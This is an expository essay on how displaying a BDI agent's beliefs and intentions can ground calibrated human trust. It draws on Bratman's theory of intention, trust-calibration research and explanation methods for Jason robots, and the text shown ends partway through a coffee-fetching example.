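# Showing an agent's beliefs and intentions as a basis for trust in autonomous teammates

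## Intentions, plans and calibrated trust

An autonomous teammate is a robot or program that works with people on a common task and chooses some of its own actions. Some are belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which store beliefs, desires (usually as goals) and intentions, and act on them. A belief is information that the program acts on, whether or not it is true. A goal is a state the agent is trying to bring about. An intention is a course of action to which the agent has committed. The program stores these states as separate records, so a designer can display them on a screen, and many designers expect that people who read them will be able to tell when the agent deserves trust.

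*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) describes Rosie, an imaginary repair robot that has to fix a terminal whose video display has failed. Picture tubes burn out regularly, so Rosie assumes that this one has and brings a replacement. When it arrives, it puts the new tube aside and reaches for a knob on the terminal. This would look like a malfunction to a technician standing nearby. The paper does not give Rosie a screen, but one could list its belief that the contrast is off, its intention to turn up the contrast, and the intention it has just dropped, which was to replace the tube. The technician would then understand why Rosie reached for the knob, and could look at the knob to check whether the belief is right.

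How much the technician learns from the second and third lines depends on what an intention is. BDI designs use the account of intention given by the philosopher Michael Bratman, the first of the paper's three authors.

### Bratman's theory of intention

In *Intention, Plans and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which people adopt early and fill in as they go. He rejected a standard view in the philosophy of action that reduces an intention to a desire and a belief. On that view, when a man raises his arm to hail a cab, his intention consists only of wanting a cab and believing that raising his arm will get him one.

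Intentions, unlike desires, have to be consistent with one another. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) observes that he can rationally want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing that he cannot do both, but that intending both would be a mistake. A person's intentions must fit into one plan that could be carried out in a world where the person's beliefs are true, a requirement Bratman calls strong consistency. He also points out that people sometimes settle on one of several options that their desires and beliefs make equally attractive. Even a complete list of those desires and beliefs would not be enough to predict the choice, but knowing the intention would be. That is a fairly good argument for putting intentions on the screen as well as beliefs and goals.

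Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) illustrates the rest of the theory with an ordinary trip. Bratman intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, so he has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. He could take a limousine in the afternoon, but he also plans to meet an old friend then, so he rules it out without comparing prices. A cab or a bus after the meeting would fit his plans. He weighs speed and convenience against cost only for those two, and he can make that choice later.

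Meanwhile his spouse is planning to meet him when he lands. The spouse only needs to know that he intends to come, not why he picked Sunday or what else he would have enjoyed doing that evening. If he intends to come, he will arrange the cab and decline any dinner invitation that clashes with the flight. These plans would fail if he reconsidered whenever something attractive turned up, so intentions also need stability, a default resistance to reconsideration.

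Donald Davidson, another philosopher of action, had likened an intention to an interim report on what seems best given present beliefs. Bratman thinks this makes intentions too easy to drop. Suppose he has chosen the theatre over a piano concert, and on the way he learns that a string quartet is also playing. He might prefer the quartet if he thought it over, but that would take time, and he has made other arrangements around the theatre. If he would gain less by switching than he would lose by reconsidering, he does better to keep to his plan. Some news does require him to reconsider, above all the discovery that he cannot do what he intended. For most other news he relies on habit, because nobody can spend all day deliberating about whether to deliberate.

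In Bratman's theory, a person can also do something intentionally without intending to do it. Bratman imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand, each with a target that is hard to hit. He knows the machines are linked so that he cannot hit both targets. He tries for both anyway and hits one. He surely hit it intentionally. But if he had intended to hit it, he must equally have intended to hit the other, and the two intentions together would be inconsistent with what he knew. Bratman concludes that he intended something, but not to hit that target. A display that lists all of an agent's intentions accurately may therefore leave out some of what the agent is deliberately doing.

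### Acting together

The spouse at the airport plans around someone else's intention, whereas teammates share a plan. In 1992 Bratman set out three features of what he called shared cooperative activity: mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support. Hoffman and Breazeal (2004), in *Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, explain them with two people carrying a table through a doorway. Responsiveness keeps their movements coordinated. Commitment to the activity assures each of them that the other will not suddenly drop an end. Commitment to support means that each will help if the other cannot manage part of the job.

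The partners' detailed plans must also mesh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* gives the example of two people who both intend to paint the house together. If one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple, they do not yet share an intention.

*A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (Bratman, 2022) gives Bratman's latest and stricter account, using the example of two people who share an intention to travel to Boston. Each intends that they travel together, and that this come about partly through the other's intention, which excludes throwing the other into the trunk of a car. Each also intends that their sub-plans mesh and that they respond to one another on the way. Each will persist, other things equal, if and only if the other does, and these facts are largely out in the open between them. Bratman offers these conditions as one sufficient set and allows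 that other mechanisms might serve the same function, so a robot with a much simpler mind than a traveller's could also share an intention.

A display can clearly help meet the requirement of openness. Two people carrying a table can talk, exchange glances and draw on a lifetime of watching other people carry things, while a person working with a robot has much less to go on. Hoffman and Breazeal draw on joint intention theory, which the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque developed. Under this theory, a team member who concludes that the goal is impossible or irrelevant must tell the others, as when someone notices that the table will not fit through the door. In Hoffman and Breazeal's own system, a humanoid robot and a person worked through tasks with buttons, and the robot asked for help when it could not perform an action. Its commitment to the goal of having a button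 on meant that it pressed again if the first press failed and left the button alone if it was already on.

The philosophers John Searle and Margaret Gilbert disagree with Bratman's account. Searle holds that a "we-intention" is a basic attitude that can't be built out of individual ones. Gilbert holds that partners are jointly committed, so neither may withdraw without the other's agreement. In practice, a robot abandoning a shared plan would have to announce it under Cohen and Levesque's account, but ask for agreement under Gilbert's. Bratman replies that shared activity often involves obligations but doesn't require them, since string players who deny owing each other anything can still play a quartet.

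A more basic objection is that nobody can intend what another person does. Hoffman (2003) made this objection in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, but suspected that the difference might be one of phrasing. Bratman answers that I can intend that *we* go to Boston if I can be confident enough that you will keep to the plan as long as I do. His theory therefore already includes some trust. If this answer also holds for machines, a person can share an intention with a robot only to the extent that the person has grounds to expect the robot to keep to the plan.

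### A design for agents with limited time

In 1988 Bratman, Israel and Pollack turned the theory of individual planning into a design for a program. In decision theory, an agent picks the available action with the highest expected value. Planning programs at the time worked out a sequence of steps in advance, assuming the world would not change in the meantime. Neither approach suits an agent whose thinking takes time, since the facts may change before it finishes thinking.

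In their proposal, an agent's existing plans reduce how much it has to deliberate. The agent stores beliefs, desires, a library of recipes for action, and the plans it has adopted. One process proposes ways to complete each unfinished plan, and another detects changes in the surroundings that open up new options. A compatibility filter then tests whether each option fits the plans already adopted, which takes little computation. The agent deliberates about the options that pass, weighing them against each other where they compete, and the option it chooses becomes a new intention. Options that fail are normally dropped, but a second mechanism, the filter override, runs in parallel and specifies conditions under which the agent will still consider an incompatible option.

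Rosie intended to fix the terminal by replacing the tube, so the filter blocked the incompatible option of turning up the contrast. The override then fired, and Rosie compared the two options and switched to the cheaper repair, turning up the contrast. Bratman and colleagues call this caution, and in this case it was worthwhile. In another of their scenarios, Rosie finds that the old tube is repairable and, after a complicated comparison, correctly decides that repairing it is slightly better than replacing it. The comparison takes so long, however, that Rosie would have done better to fit the new tube and move on to the next job. In a third scenario, Rosie ignores a spare tube on the spot that is slightly superior to the one it brought. This is boldness, and it is worthwhile if deliberating would have displaced more important work.

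Making Rosie less prone to pointless deliberation also makes it more prone to missing real improvements, so no setting of the override avoids both kinds of error. The philosopher Fabrizio Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, adds that this is unavoidable in principle, because the override must take less computation than deliberation, and an agent whose override perfectly predicted the outcome of deliberation would have no use for deliberation. The 1988 paper left the contents of the override open, and Cariani finds that most later work on BDI agents either ignored the problem or replaced it with a different one. He suggests that an agent should reconsider when an incompatible option looks good enough on a single dimension that takes almost no computation to check.

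When Rosie's screen shows a belief that a better tube is on the bench and an intention to use the worse one, the technician cannot tell from those two lines alone whether the robot is broken or is doing what a well-designed agent with a full schedule should do.

Some philosophers still maintain that intentions reduce to beliefs and desires. Cariani thinks this hardly matters for artificial agents, and he seems right. Even if they do reduce, a program of this kind represents intentions separately, and they have their own effects on what the agent considers next. The separate representation also makes it possible to display them.

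### Trust, reliance and calibration

Increasing trust is the wrong target for the display, as Lee and See explain in *Trust in automation* (2004). They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance, by contrast, is behaviour, such as accepting the agent's plan or leaving the agent unsupervised. Trust does not always lead to reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, and operators who trust a system but trust their own skill more tend to work by hand.

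Trustworthiness belongs to the agent. It consists of the qualities that make relying on the agent reasonable. Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021), in *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness*, write the relation as

$$T(x, y) = B_x(TW_y(x))$$

which means that the trust of *x* in *y* is what *x* believes about the trustworthiness of *y* towards *x*. (Lee and See would call trust an attitude that rests on such beliefs, which is a small difference here.) Trust is appropriate when the belief is correct. Someone who hands the wheel to an agent that cannot drive has trusted too much, and someone who walks although the agent drives perfectly well has trusted too little.

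Lee and See give examples of people trusting automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. More trust would have helped only in the mills, so Lee and See advise designers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust."

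Calibration is their word for the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. They add two finer measures. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust varies with the automation's level of capability. Specificity is how closely that trust is tied to a particular function of the system, or to its capability at a particular moment. A person may have the right level of trust overall but still score badly on resolution and specificity.

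Suppose an agent like Rosie diagnoses 100 faults, 50 routine and 50 unusual. It gets 45 of the routine ones and 15 of the unusual ones right. Ana and Ben each decide, fault by fault, whether to accept the agent's diagnosis or make their own. Working alone, each is right half the time on both kinds of fault. Trust here means the chance a person gives the agent of being right, and each person accepts a diagnosis when their trust is above 50%.

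| | 50 routine faults | 50 unusual faults | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's success rate | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Ana's trust | 60 | 60 | 60 on average |
| Ben's trust | 90 | 30 | 60 on average |
| Correct diagnoses, Ana with agent | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Correct diagnoses, Ben with agent | 45 | 25 | 70 |

Both averages equal the agent's true success rate, so Ana and Ben would both appear perfectly calibrated on a questionnaire that asked for a single overall figure. But Ben gets ten more right because he takes over on the unusual faults, while Ana accepts everything. Suppose a persuasive screen raised Ben's trust on unusual faults from 30 to 55 and changed nothing else. His average trust would rise to 72.5, which an experimenter who measured only trust would call a success, but he would begin to accept the bad diagnoses and his total would fall to 60.

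Lee and See review a study in which pilots became more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when the aid included detailed pictures. Other results are more encouraging. A small fault with unpredictable effects lowered trust more than a large, constant one did, and people will use faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. These results suggest that people can tolerate an agent's failures if they can see where it fails.

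According to Lee and See, a person needs three kinds of information to judge where to trust automation. Performance is what the automation does, including its record of success. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether they intended the present use. Displayed beliefs and intentions are mostly information about process. A displayed goal is close to information about purpose, but a robot can pursue its goal in a job its designers never meant it to do. Rosie's screen has no information about performance, such as how often its diagnoses turn out right. Lee and See accept that people can estimate performance from an understanding of process, and much of the hope for these displays depends on people being able to do so. Ana could make such an estimate if the screen marked the burned-out tube as an assumption that Rosie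 had not tested.

Anyone who wants to know whether such a display is a sound basis for trust therefore has three questions to ask.

1. Does the report match the states that drove the action? This match is the report's fidelity. A program could print a sensible line about the contrast knob while something else entirely moved the arm.
2. Are the beliefs true? On the way to the terminal, a display with perfect fidelity would have shown Rosie's assumption that the tube had burned out. The tube was fine.
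3. Does the reader rely on the agent more when it is right and less when it is wrong? Answering this takes an experiment with people, and the experimenter has to count the agent's good and bad cases separately, because on average trust Ana and Ben look the same.

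## A household robot: what the program stores and how its log answers questions

Rosie is imaginary, so nobody can compare its screen with a running program. The comparison is possible for a household robot that fetches beer, the standard teaching example of Jason, a platform for writing BDI agents. The owner asks for a beer, and the robot goes to the fridge and brings one back, or orders more if the fridge is empty. Like most BDI robots, it exists only in simulation. (An exception is Hermes, the subject of *An Extended BDI Case Study Toward Campus Mail Delivery*, a physical robot that uses Jason to find its way through the tunnels of Carleton University.)

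The software descends from the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which Michael Georgeff, Amy Lansky and others built in the 1980s at SRI International, a research institute in California. An early application diagnosed faults in the space shuttle's thrusters. Georgeff later worked with Anand Rao at the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute, where they turned much of Bratman's theory into a logic with separate operators for belief, goal and intention (Rao and Georgeff 1991, *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*). Proving theorems in such a logic takes too long for an agent that has to act in real time, so *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff 1995) described a simplified PRS as a practical design. In 1996 Rao condensed this family of systems into a small language, AgentSpeak, and Jason runs an extended version of it. Rao and Georgeff conceded that a BDI system need not keep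 beliefs, desires and intentions in separate data structures, but they chose to keep them separate partly to help the system communicate with people.

### Seven plans

*Ex-Plan* (Davies and Esfandiari, 2026) uses a small version of the robot that has seven plans. The programmer writes the plans in advance, and the robot only chooses among them. Each plan has a trigger (the event that calls it up), a condition that the robot's beliefs must meet, and a list of steps.

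| Plan | Trigger | Condition | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | The owner asks for a beer | None | Adopt the goal that the owner has a beer |
| p2 | The stock of beer is zero | None | Remove the belief that beer is available in the fridge |
| p3 | The goal that the owner has a beer | The robot has no beer, beer is available in the fridge, and the robot is at the fridge | Open the fridge, take a beer, adopt the goal again |
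| p4 | The same goal | The robot is not at the fridge | Move towards the fridge, adopt the goal again |
| p5 | The same goal | The robot is at the fridge and beer is not available there | Order five beers |
| p6 | The same goal | The robot has a beer and is not with the owner | Move towards the owner, adopt the goal again |
| p7 | The same goal | The robot has a beer and is with the owner | Deliver the beer, remove the belief that the robot has one |

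In a condition, the word "not" means only that a belief is missing from the store. "Beer is not available" therefore holds if the robot has looked and found none, or if it has never had any information about the fridge. Displaying this condition as "there is no beer in the fridge" would overstate what the condition means.

### From the request to the order

A program in AgentSpeak runs by repeating a reasoning cycle.

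1. It perceives, which means that it reads its sensors and its messages.
2. It updates its beliefs. Lecture slides from the University of Liverpool give Jason's default method, which adds every new percept to the store and removes every belief that the robot no longer perceives. Each change creates an event.
3. It selects one event from those waiting. A new goal counts as an event too.
4. It finds the relevant plans, whose triggers match the event.
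5. It tests the conditions of these plans against its beliefs. The plans that pass are applicable.
6. It adopts one applicable plan as an intention.
7. It executes a step of an intention and begins again.

In the log that Davies and Esfandiari print, the robot starts with the beliefs that the stock of beer is one and that beer is available in the fridge. In cycle 3 the owner asks for a beer. The program stores the request as a belief, and this change creates an event. Only plan p1 has a trigger that matches the event, so the robot adopts it. The plan's single step creates the goal that the owner has a beer.

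The new goal is the event for cycle 4 and makes plans p3 to p7 relevant. The robot is not at the fridge, which rules out p3 and p5. It has no beer, which rules out p6 and p7. That leaves p4, so the robot forms the intention to move towards the fridge and then take up the goal again.

By cycle 8 the robot has arrived at the fridge. It gains the beliefs that it is at the fridge and that the stock of beer is zero, and it loses the belief that beer is available there. It then selects p5, the only plan whose condition now holds, and orders five beers.

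In cycle 9 the robot selects p2, whose only step is to remove the belief that beer is available, but that belief is already gone. Because p2 ran after the order, something outside the plans must have removed the belief, and Davies and Esfandiari assume that the robot perceived the empty fridge. Someone reading only the program would guess that p2 removed the belief, because no other plan does. This risk of getting the history wrong is a good reason to build explanations from logs.

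### How long a displayed intention lasts

While the robot is on its way, a screen could show its intention to go to the fridge. How long the owner can count on that intention depends on the conditions under which the robot drops it, which Rao and Georgeff call the agent's commitment strategy. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded, and refuses any change in its beliefs or desires that would conflict with the intention. A single-minded agent lets its beliefs change, and also drops the intention when it no longer believes it can succeed. An open-minded agent drops the intention in either of these cases, and also when it no longer has the desire behind it.

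Suppose the fridge door jams while the robot is fetching a beer. A blindly committed robot keeps pulling. A single-minded robot stops once it believes the door will not open, but if the door works and the owner calls out that he would rather have tea, it still fetches the beer. An open-minded robot stops in both cases. To predict the blindly committed robot, the owner needs to see only its intention. For the single-minded robot, he also needs to see its beliefs about whether the plan can work, and for the open-minded robot, he needs to see its desires as well.

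Rao and Georgeff's own example is OASIS, an air traffic system under trial at Sydney airport in 1995. One of its agents decides the order in which aircraft land. The agent is single-minded, meaning that it keeps to the order until it believes that all the aircraft have landed, or no longer believes that the next one can meet its assigned time. Under classical decision theory, the agent would recalculate everything whenever the wind changed. A person reading the landing order in OASIS knows that it will stand through changes in the wind until one of those two conditions is met.

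Rao and Georgeff leave the choice of strategy to the user, who can fit it to the application. In the beer robot, the strategy is a by-product of the seven plans. Three of them, p3, p4 and p6, end by adopting the same goal again, so the robot chooses again how to pursue it after each move. A screen would show one steady goal and a series of short-lived intentions. None of the plans reacts if the owner changes his mind. Jason has commands for dropping an intention or a goal, but the programmer has to write them into a plan. A screen would be much more useful if it showed each intention with the condition that would end it. The stored intention does not contain that condition, so a designer would have to work it out from the plan library.

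### Why order beer and not take one from the fridge?

An owner who finds five beers on his bill will probably ask a contrastive question, "why X and not Y?" X is the fact, ordering beer, and Y is the foil, taking one from the fridge. Davies and Esfandiari draw on research into how people explain things to one another, which shows that people who ask "why?" usually have a foil in mind, even when they don't mention it, and want to know what made the difference. The owner already knows that he asked for a beer and that the robot went to the fridge.

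Ex-Plan takes the robot's log, an event in it, and a foil. It first finds the plan that produced the event, using a recorded link if the log has one and otherwise searching backwards for the last plan selected under the same intention. Here, p5 produced the order. Ex-Plan then searches the plan library for plans that include the foil, taking a beer, as a step, and finds only p3. If several plans included it, Ex-Plan would pick the one whose trigger and conditions overlap most with those of the real plan, on the assumption that the owner has the closest alternative in mind.

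The next step is a comparison. Let Pre(π) stand for the trigger and conditions of a plan π, with R for the real plan and F for the foil plan. The differing conditions are

$$\Delta = \mathrm{Pre}(\pi_F) \setminus \mathrm{Pre}(\pi_R)$$

which means everything that the foil plan requires and the real plan does not. For each of these conditions, Ex-Plan then looks for the last event, before the robot selected the real plan, that left the condition unmet. In this case it finds the loss, in cycle 8, of the belief that beer was available. The answer is that the robot lost this belief, therefore selected p5, and therefore ordered beer.

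Davies and Esfandiari report one differing condition, that beer is available in the fridge. Their listing actually gives two:

$$\mathrm{Pre}(p3) = \{\text{goal},\ \text{not has(beer)},\ \text{available(beer,fridge)},\ \text{at(fridge)}\}$$

$$\mathrm{Pre}(p5) = \{\text{goal},\ \text{at(fridge)},\ \text{not available(beer,fridge)}\}$$

$$\mathrm{Pre}(p3) \setminus \mathrm{Pre}(p5) = \{\text{not has(beer)},\ \text{available(beer,fridge)}\}$$

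The extra condition, "not has(beer)", requires that the robot is not already holding a beer. This was true the whole time, so the condition blocked nothing and the final answer is still right. Perhaps an earlier draft of p5 also contained "not has(beer)". Davies and Esfandiari list it among the reasons for ordering when they compare Ex-Plan with Michael Winikoff's method, which works on a tree of goals and plans. If a screen stopped at the comparison and showed both conditions, the owner might wrongly conclude that the robot was already holding a beer.

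The search for an event, as Davies and Esfandiari define it, also finds nothing both for a condition that always held and for one that never held, so an owner who got no answer could not tell which was the case. If the robot had never had a belief about beer in the fridge, for example, p3 could never have applied, but the log would contain no moment at which it stopped applying. Replaying the beliefs up to the choice of plan and testing each condition would distinguish the two cases.

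Davies and Esfandiari also tried Ex-Plan on a cleaning robot that skips the dining room and on a car that turns left where it usually turns right. For the robot, Ex-Plan finds that the dining room stopped being the next room on the list and that the robot had received news of heavy foot traffic there. A person would clearly want to know about the foot traffic. For the car, Ex-Plan finds that the car lost its belief that the route went right, which is true but gives the passenger almost no information. The car lost that belief because of a report of heavy traffic, which is one step further back in the log. Ex-Plan has an optional step that looks for such earlier causes when the log records enough to trace them. All three tests were scripted runs on a small interpreter that Davies and Esfandiari wrote, and no owner or passenger judged the answers.

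The seven plans include a harder case, not shown in the printed log, in which the robot could have done what the owner expected. If there is beer in the fridge, the robot takes one and sets off towards the owner under p6. As soon as it leaves the fridge, p4 also applies, because its only condition is that the robot is not at the fridge. By default, Jason picks the first applicable plan in the listing, so it would select p4 and the robot would go back to the fridge with the beer in its hand.

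If the owner asks why the robot moved towards the fridge and not towards him, the differing conditions are that the robot has a beer and that it is not with the owner. Both conditions held, so nothing blocked p6. The robot chose p4 because the programmer listed it first. Davies and Esfandiari acknowledge that when two plans are both applicable, Ex-Plan can explain the choice only if the log also records why the platform preferred one of them.

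### Finding the disagreement through dialogue

Ex-Plan assumes that the robot's log contains the one fact the owner is missing. Dennis and Oren (2021), in *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue*, assume that two parties each have a full version of what happened, including their own copy of the plans and their own record of the robot's percepts and beliefs. The parties reveal their versions to each other a piece at a time until they find where the versions differ. Under the rules, a party may only ask why an action did or did not happen, name the plan it thinks the robot selected, state that a belief held over some stretch of time, or accept or contradict the other's statement.

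In one example, a Mars rover has to drive to a waypoint, continue to a second site and drill there, but it stops at the waypoint. The human asks why it did not make the second move at time 17, and the rover asks why it should have. The human names a plan, and the rover asks why it should have chosen that plan. The human gives three beliefs: the rover had been at the waypoint since time 14, it had held the goal of reaching the second site since time 11, and the terrain had been safe since time 6. The rover accepts the first two but answers that the terrain had been unsafe since time 15. When the human asks why, the rover replies that it perceived this at time 15. The dialogue ends there because a percept comes from outside the program.

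In another example, barrels and a wall at a storage site are due for inspection on the same day. The robot inspects the barrels, but the human expected it to inspect the wall. This time both parties agree about the facts. The dialogue ends when the human says that the wall has precedence in their own copy of the plan library. Ex-Plan would have found nothing, since the wall was due and no event had blocked the plan to inspect it.

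Dennis and Oren prove that every such dialogue ends, because each reply either closes a question or moves the discussion to an earlier time. They also prove that when the parties disagree about an action, some dialogue will trace the disagreement to a percept, a plan that one of them lacks, or a difference in the order of the plans. In their examples, the "human" was a second program. The proofs assume that both parties apply the rules of the language without mistakes. People forget things and make errors in reasoning, and Dennis and Oren leave such cases to future work. The beer robot's owner would also probably struggle to name a plan from its library, since his account of events includes little more than his belief that there was beer in the fridge. The method seems better suited to an engineer who knows the program. Ex-Plan requires only a foil, though even that must be in the program's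 vocabulary.

### One log, three levels of explanation

The owner and the engineer need different descriptions of the same behaviour. *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) proposes three levels of description. The implementation level is for developers and stays close to the raw log. The design level is for software architects and describes behaviour in terms of beliefs, goals and intentions. The domain level is for the people who use the robot and includes only terms such as requests, deliveries and refusals. Each level has its own list of event types and a rule for which events explain which. The two higher levels also map patterns of events from the level below to their own events.

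The example is a fuller version of the beer robot from the textbook on Jason, in which the Department of Health limits the owner to ten beers a day. When the owner has had too many, the robot refuses and sends him a message about the rule. The implementation-level explanation for that message is the goal that the owner has a beer, because explanations at that level always give the goal behind an action. The design-level explanation is an intention to handle the failure of that goal. Only the domain-level explanation gives the daily limit, which is what the owner wanted to know.

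The prototype does not yet include the domain level. To build it, someone who knows the domain would have to specify in advance that reaching the limit explains a refusal, and which pattern of goals and plans counts as such a refusal. The clearest answer would then depend on both the stored states and a human's interpretation of the program.

Even at the lower levels, the wording can mislead. In Yan and colleagues' implementation-level example of the refusal, the last entry records that the program removed the goal "because the goal is achieved", although the owner has no beer. The design-level account of the same episode begins with a goal that the robot cannot accomplish. This happens because Jason counts a goal as achieved when the plan for it has run to the end, so "goal achieved" on a screen may mean only that the steps have finished. The program doesn't check the outcome in the world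 unless the programmer adds a test, as in the textbook robot's delivery plan, which checks for the belief that the owner has the beer. Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge worked out plan patterns that include such tests.

When the robot refuses a beer, it tells its owner that it may not give him more than ten a day. But the program's test blocks the next beer only if he has already had more than ten, so he gets an eleventh, and the robot refuses only when he asks for a twelfth. The programmer wrote the message and the test separately, and nothing in the program keeps them consistent. Even with the robot's beliefs, goals and intentions all on record, a report can fail to match what drove the action if it is a sentence that someone typed in beforehand.

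Ex-Plan would have trouble with this refusal too. The robot uses a rule that counts the day's beers to work out whether the owner has had too much. It never stores "too much" as a belief, so no log entry marks the change. Davies and Esfandiari list derived conditions like this among the cases their method cannot yet handle.

Yan and colleagues show the benefit of a readable log by planting a bug. They delete the step in which the robot, after a supermarket delivery, records that there is beer in the fridge again, so the robot orders five more. The ordinary console output shows only a second delivery. The generated narrative shows that the robot chose the plan whose condition is that no beer is available, and a developer who knows that the supermarket has just delivered can see that this belief is out of date. The log accurately records the states that drove the action, including the false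 belief. Given the same log, Ex-Plan would point to the earlier event, when the fridge ran out, that removed the belief that beer was available. That event did happen, but the fault is a missing update, which leaves no entry to point to. The developer finds it by comparing the displayed belief with something he knows independently, much as the technician in Rosie's case could look at the contrast knob.

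The prototype answers only questions about what the robot did, so the owner cannot ask why it did not bring him a beer. Yan and colleagues had not tested the prototype with users.

### What the program does not store

Each of these methods traces the robot's behavior back to its percepts and no further. In Yan and colleagues' framework a new percept has no explanation, and Dennis and Oren's dialogue ends when it reaches one. In Davies and Esfandiari's log, the stock goes from one beer to none although the robot takes nothing. Somebody else may have drunk the beer, or in a real kitchen the camera may have missed it. With Jason's default update, the robot drops its belief about a bottle as soon as the milk hides it from the camera. Rao and Georgeff acknowledged this limit, writing that beliefs only need to represent the likely state of the world and that assumptions about the accuracy of sensors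 sometimes fail in practice.

Jason records whether each belief came from perception, from another agent or from the robot itself. The textbook robot starts with the belief that there is beer in the fridge because the programmer wrote that belief into it. Like Rosie's burned-out tube, this is an assumption that nobody has tested, and a screen could use the recorded source to mark it as one. The source would be easy to display and is probably the most useful information in the store for someone deciding whether to believe the robot. The practical systems that Rao and Georgeff describe cannot hold a belief with an "or" in it, such as that the beer is in the fridge or in the cellar, so a robot built this way has to pick one or believe neither.

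The programmer's reasons are missing as well. The robot stores the number ten and the name of the Department of Health, but not the reason for the limit. It also doesn't store why it orders five beers at a time, or why the storage robot inspects barrels before walls. In OASIS, an aircraft could arrive on time in many ways, such as by flying low at full speed. But the programmers wanted to save fuel, so they gave the aircraft agents only the routes that use the least. A controller who asked an agent why it did not fly low and fast would find no plan for doing so, and no mention of fuel in the agent's reasons.

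Agent programs often have no separate store of desires. In their 1991 logic, Rao and Georgeff treated goals as desires that the agent has chosen and that are consistent with one another, which implies that the agent also has desires it did not choose. Jason has no separate store for those. Dennis and Oren's language encodes even goals as beliefs. The word "desire" on a screen may therefore be a label that the designer picked. *Towards a Multi-Level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agent Systems* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2023) presents an earlier version of the three-level framework. It treated a goal as a desire until the robot found a plan for it, and had the robot announce it in the first person as "a new desire". Two years later, Yan, Burattini and colleagues called the same kind of entry a goal, explaining that in Jason every desire becomes a goal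 at once.

A list of intentions also leaves out what the agent expects to happen but is not trying to bring about. Rao and Georgeff designed their logic to allow this. In their example, a person who believes that fillings always hurt goes to the dentist intending to get a filling, but does not intend the pain. That is surely right as an account of intention, but a teammate who has to put up with the side effects of a robot's plan would want to see them too. A display of the patient's beliefs would at least include the expected pain. The seven-plan robot has no belief about what five more beers will cost, so a screen could not warn the owner even if it displayed everything the program stores.

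## A coffee-fetching agent: choosing which reasons to give

The beer robot's log records what the robot believed and which plan it adopted, but the program has no record of one option being better than another. People often mention such preferences when they explain their choices. A visitor who walks past a free coffee machine on the way to a café will probably tell a puzzled colleague that the machine's coffee is awful.

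The psychologist Bertram Malle calls this kind of reason a valuing. According to Knobe and Malle, people explain intentional behaviour mostly by reasons, which are the beliefs, desires and valuings that someone acted on. The visitor believes that the café is open, wants a coffee, and values the café's coffee above the machine's. Malle holds that a valuing expresses a good or bad feeling about an action or its results, and argues that it is neither a belief nor a desire.

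Malle, in *Attributions as Behavior Explanations*, offered his theory as an alternative to the textbook model of Harold Kelley, in which people explain behaviour by looking for whatever varies with it. Knobe and Malle also object to classifying every explanation as about either the situation or the person's traits. Their example is a man who ran away because he thought there was a bear in the room. His belief explains why he ran even if there was no bear, but it is not part of the situation and is hardly a personality trait.

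A person who acts for a reason must also have had that reason in mind. Other causes of behavior don't require this awareness. For example, someone may grind their teeth because they are nervous and never notice they are doing it. The matching requirement for a program is fidelity, which means that the reason it gives must have driven its choice.

Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) includes an argument by Maartje de Graaf and Malle that artificial agents should be explained in the terms people use for one another, because people assign human-like traits to these agents and so will expect such explanations. In a later study that supports this, Albrecht, Quillien, Lucas and several colleagues (2024) asked 54 people to explain what an autonomous vehicle did in 14 scenarios, and found that people attributed purposes to it.

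Designers less often mention the social side of Malle's theory. Metapsychology's review of his 2004 book, *How the Mind Explains Behavior*, describes explanations as both thoughts about why something happened and verbal actions that help people manage their dealings with others. People choose which reasons to give partly for the effect on the listener. A program that copies human explanation may affect listeners in the same way, whether or not its designer intends it.

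### The coffee tree

*Why Bad Coffee?* (Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for BDI agents to explain their actions using all three kinds of reason. Its example is Jo, an academic visiting another university, who needs coffee and has three ways to get it.

| Option | Available if | Steps | Quality | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | A staff card is available | Get a staff card, go to the kitchen, get coffee | Bad | Free |
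| Colleague's office | Ann, the colleague, is in | Go to the office, take a pod, make coffee | Good | Free |
| Shop | Jo has money | Go to the shop, pay, get coffee | Very good | High |

The method needs these options as a goal-plan tree, a diagram of everything an agent could do to achieve a goal. The goal is at the top, smaller goals are below it, and actions are at the tips of the branches. Some goals require all the branches beneath them, often in a fixed order. Others require only one, and each of their branches can have a condition that must hold before the agent may take it. An action has preconditions, which must hold before it starts, and postconditions, which hold once it is done. Many BDI programs, including ones written like the beer robot's, fit this form.

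The top of the tree is the goal of getting coffee, and the agent must choose one of the three branches below it. Each branch is a sequence of steps. In the first step of the kitchen branch, the agent must also choose between using its own staff card and borrowing a colleague's.

Valuings enter the tree as preferences between options. Jo cares most about quality, then about saving money, and then about a short walk. The designer labels each option with its quality, price and distance from Jo's starting point, and the program uses these labels to compare the options. The labels also let an agent report a trade-off. If it picks the kitchen even though it ranks quality first, it can explain that the kitchen was cheaper and closer than the shop.

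### Collecting the reasons

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives the current version of the rules. The program answers "why did you do X?" by working through the tree and the record of what the agent did.

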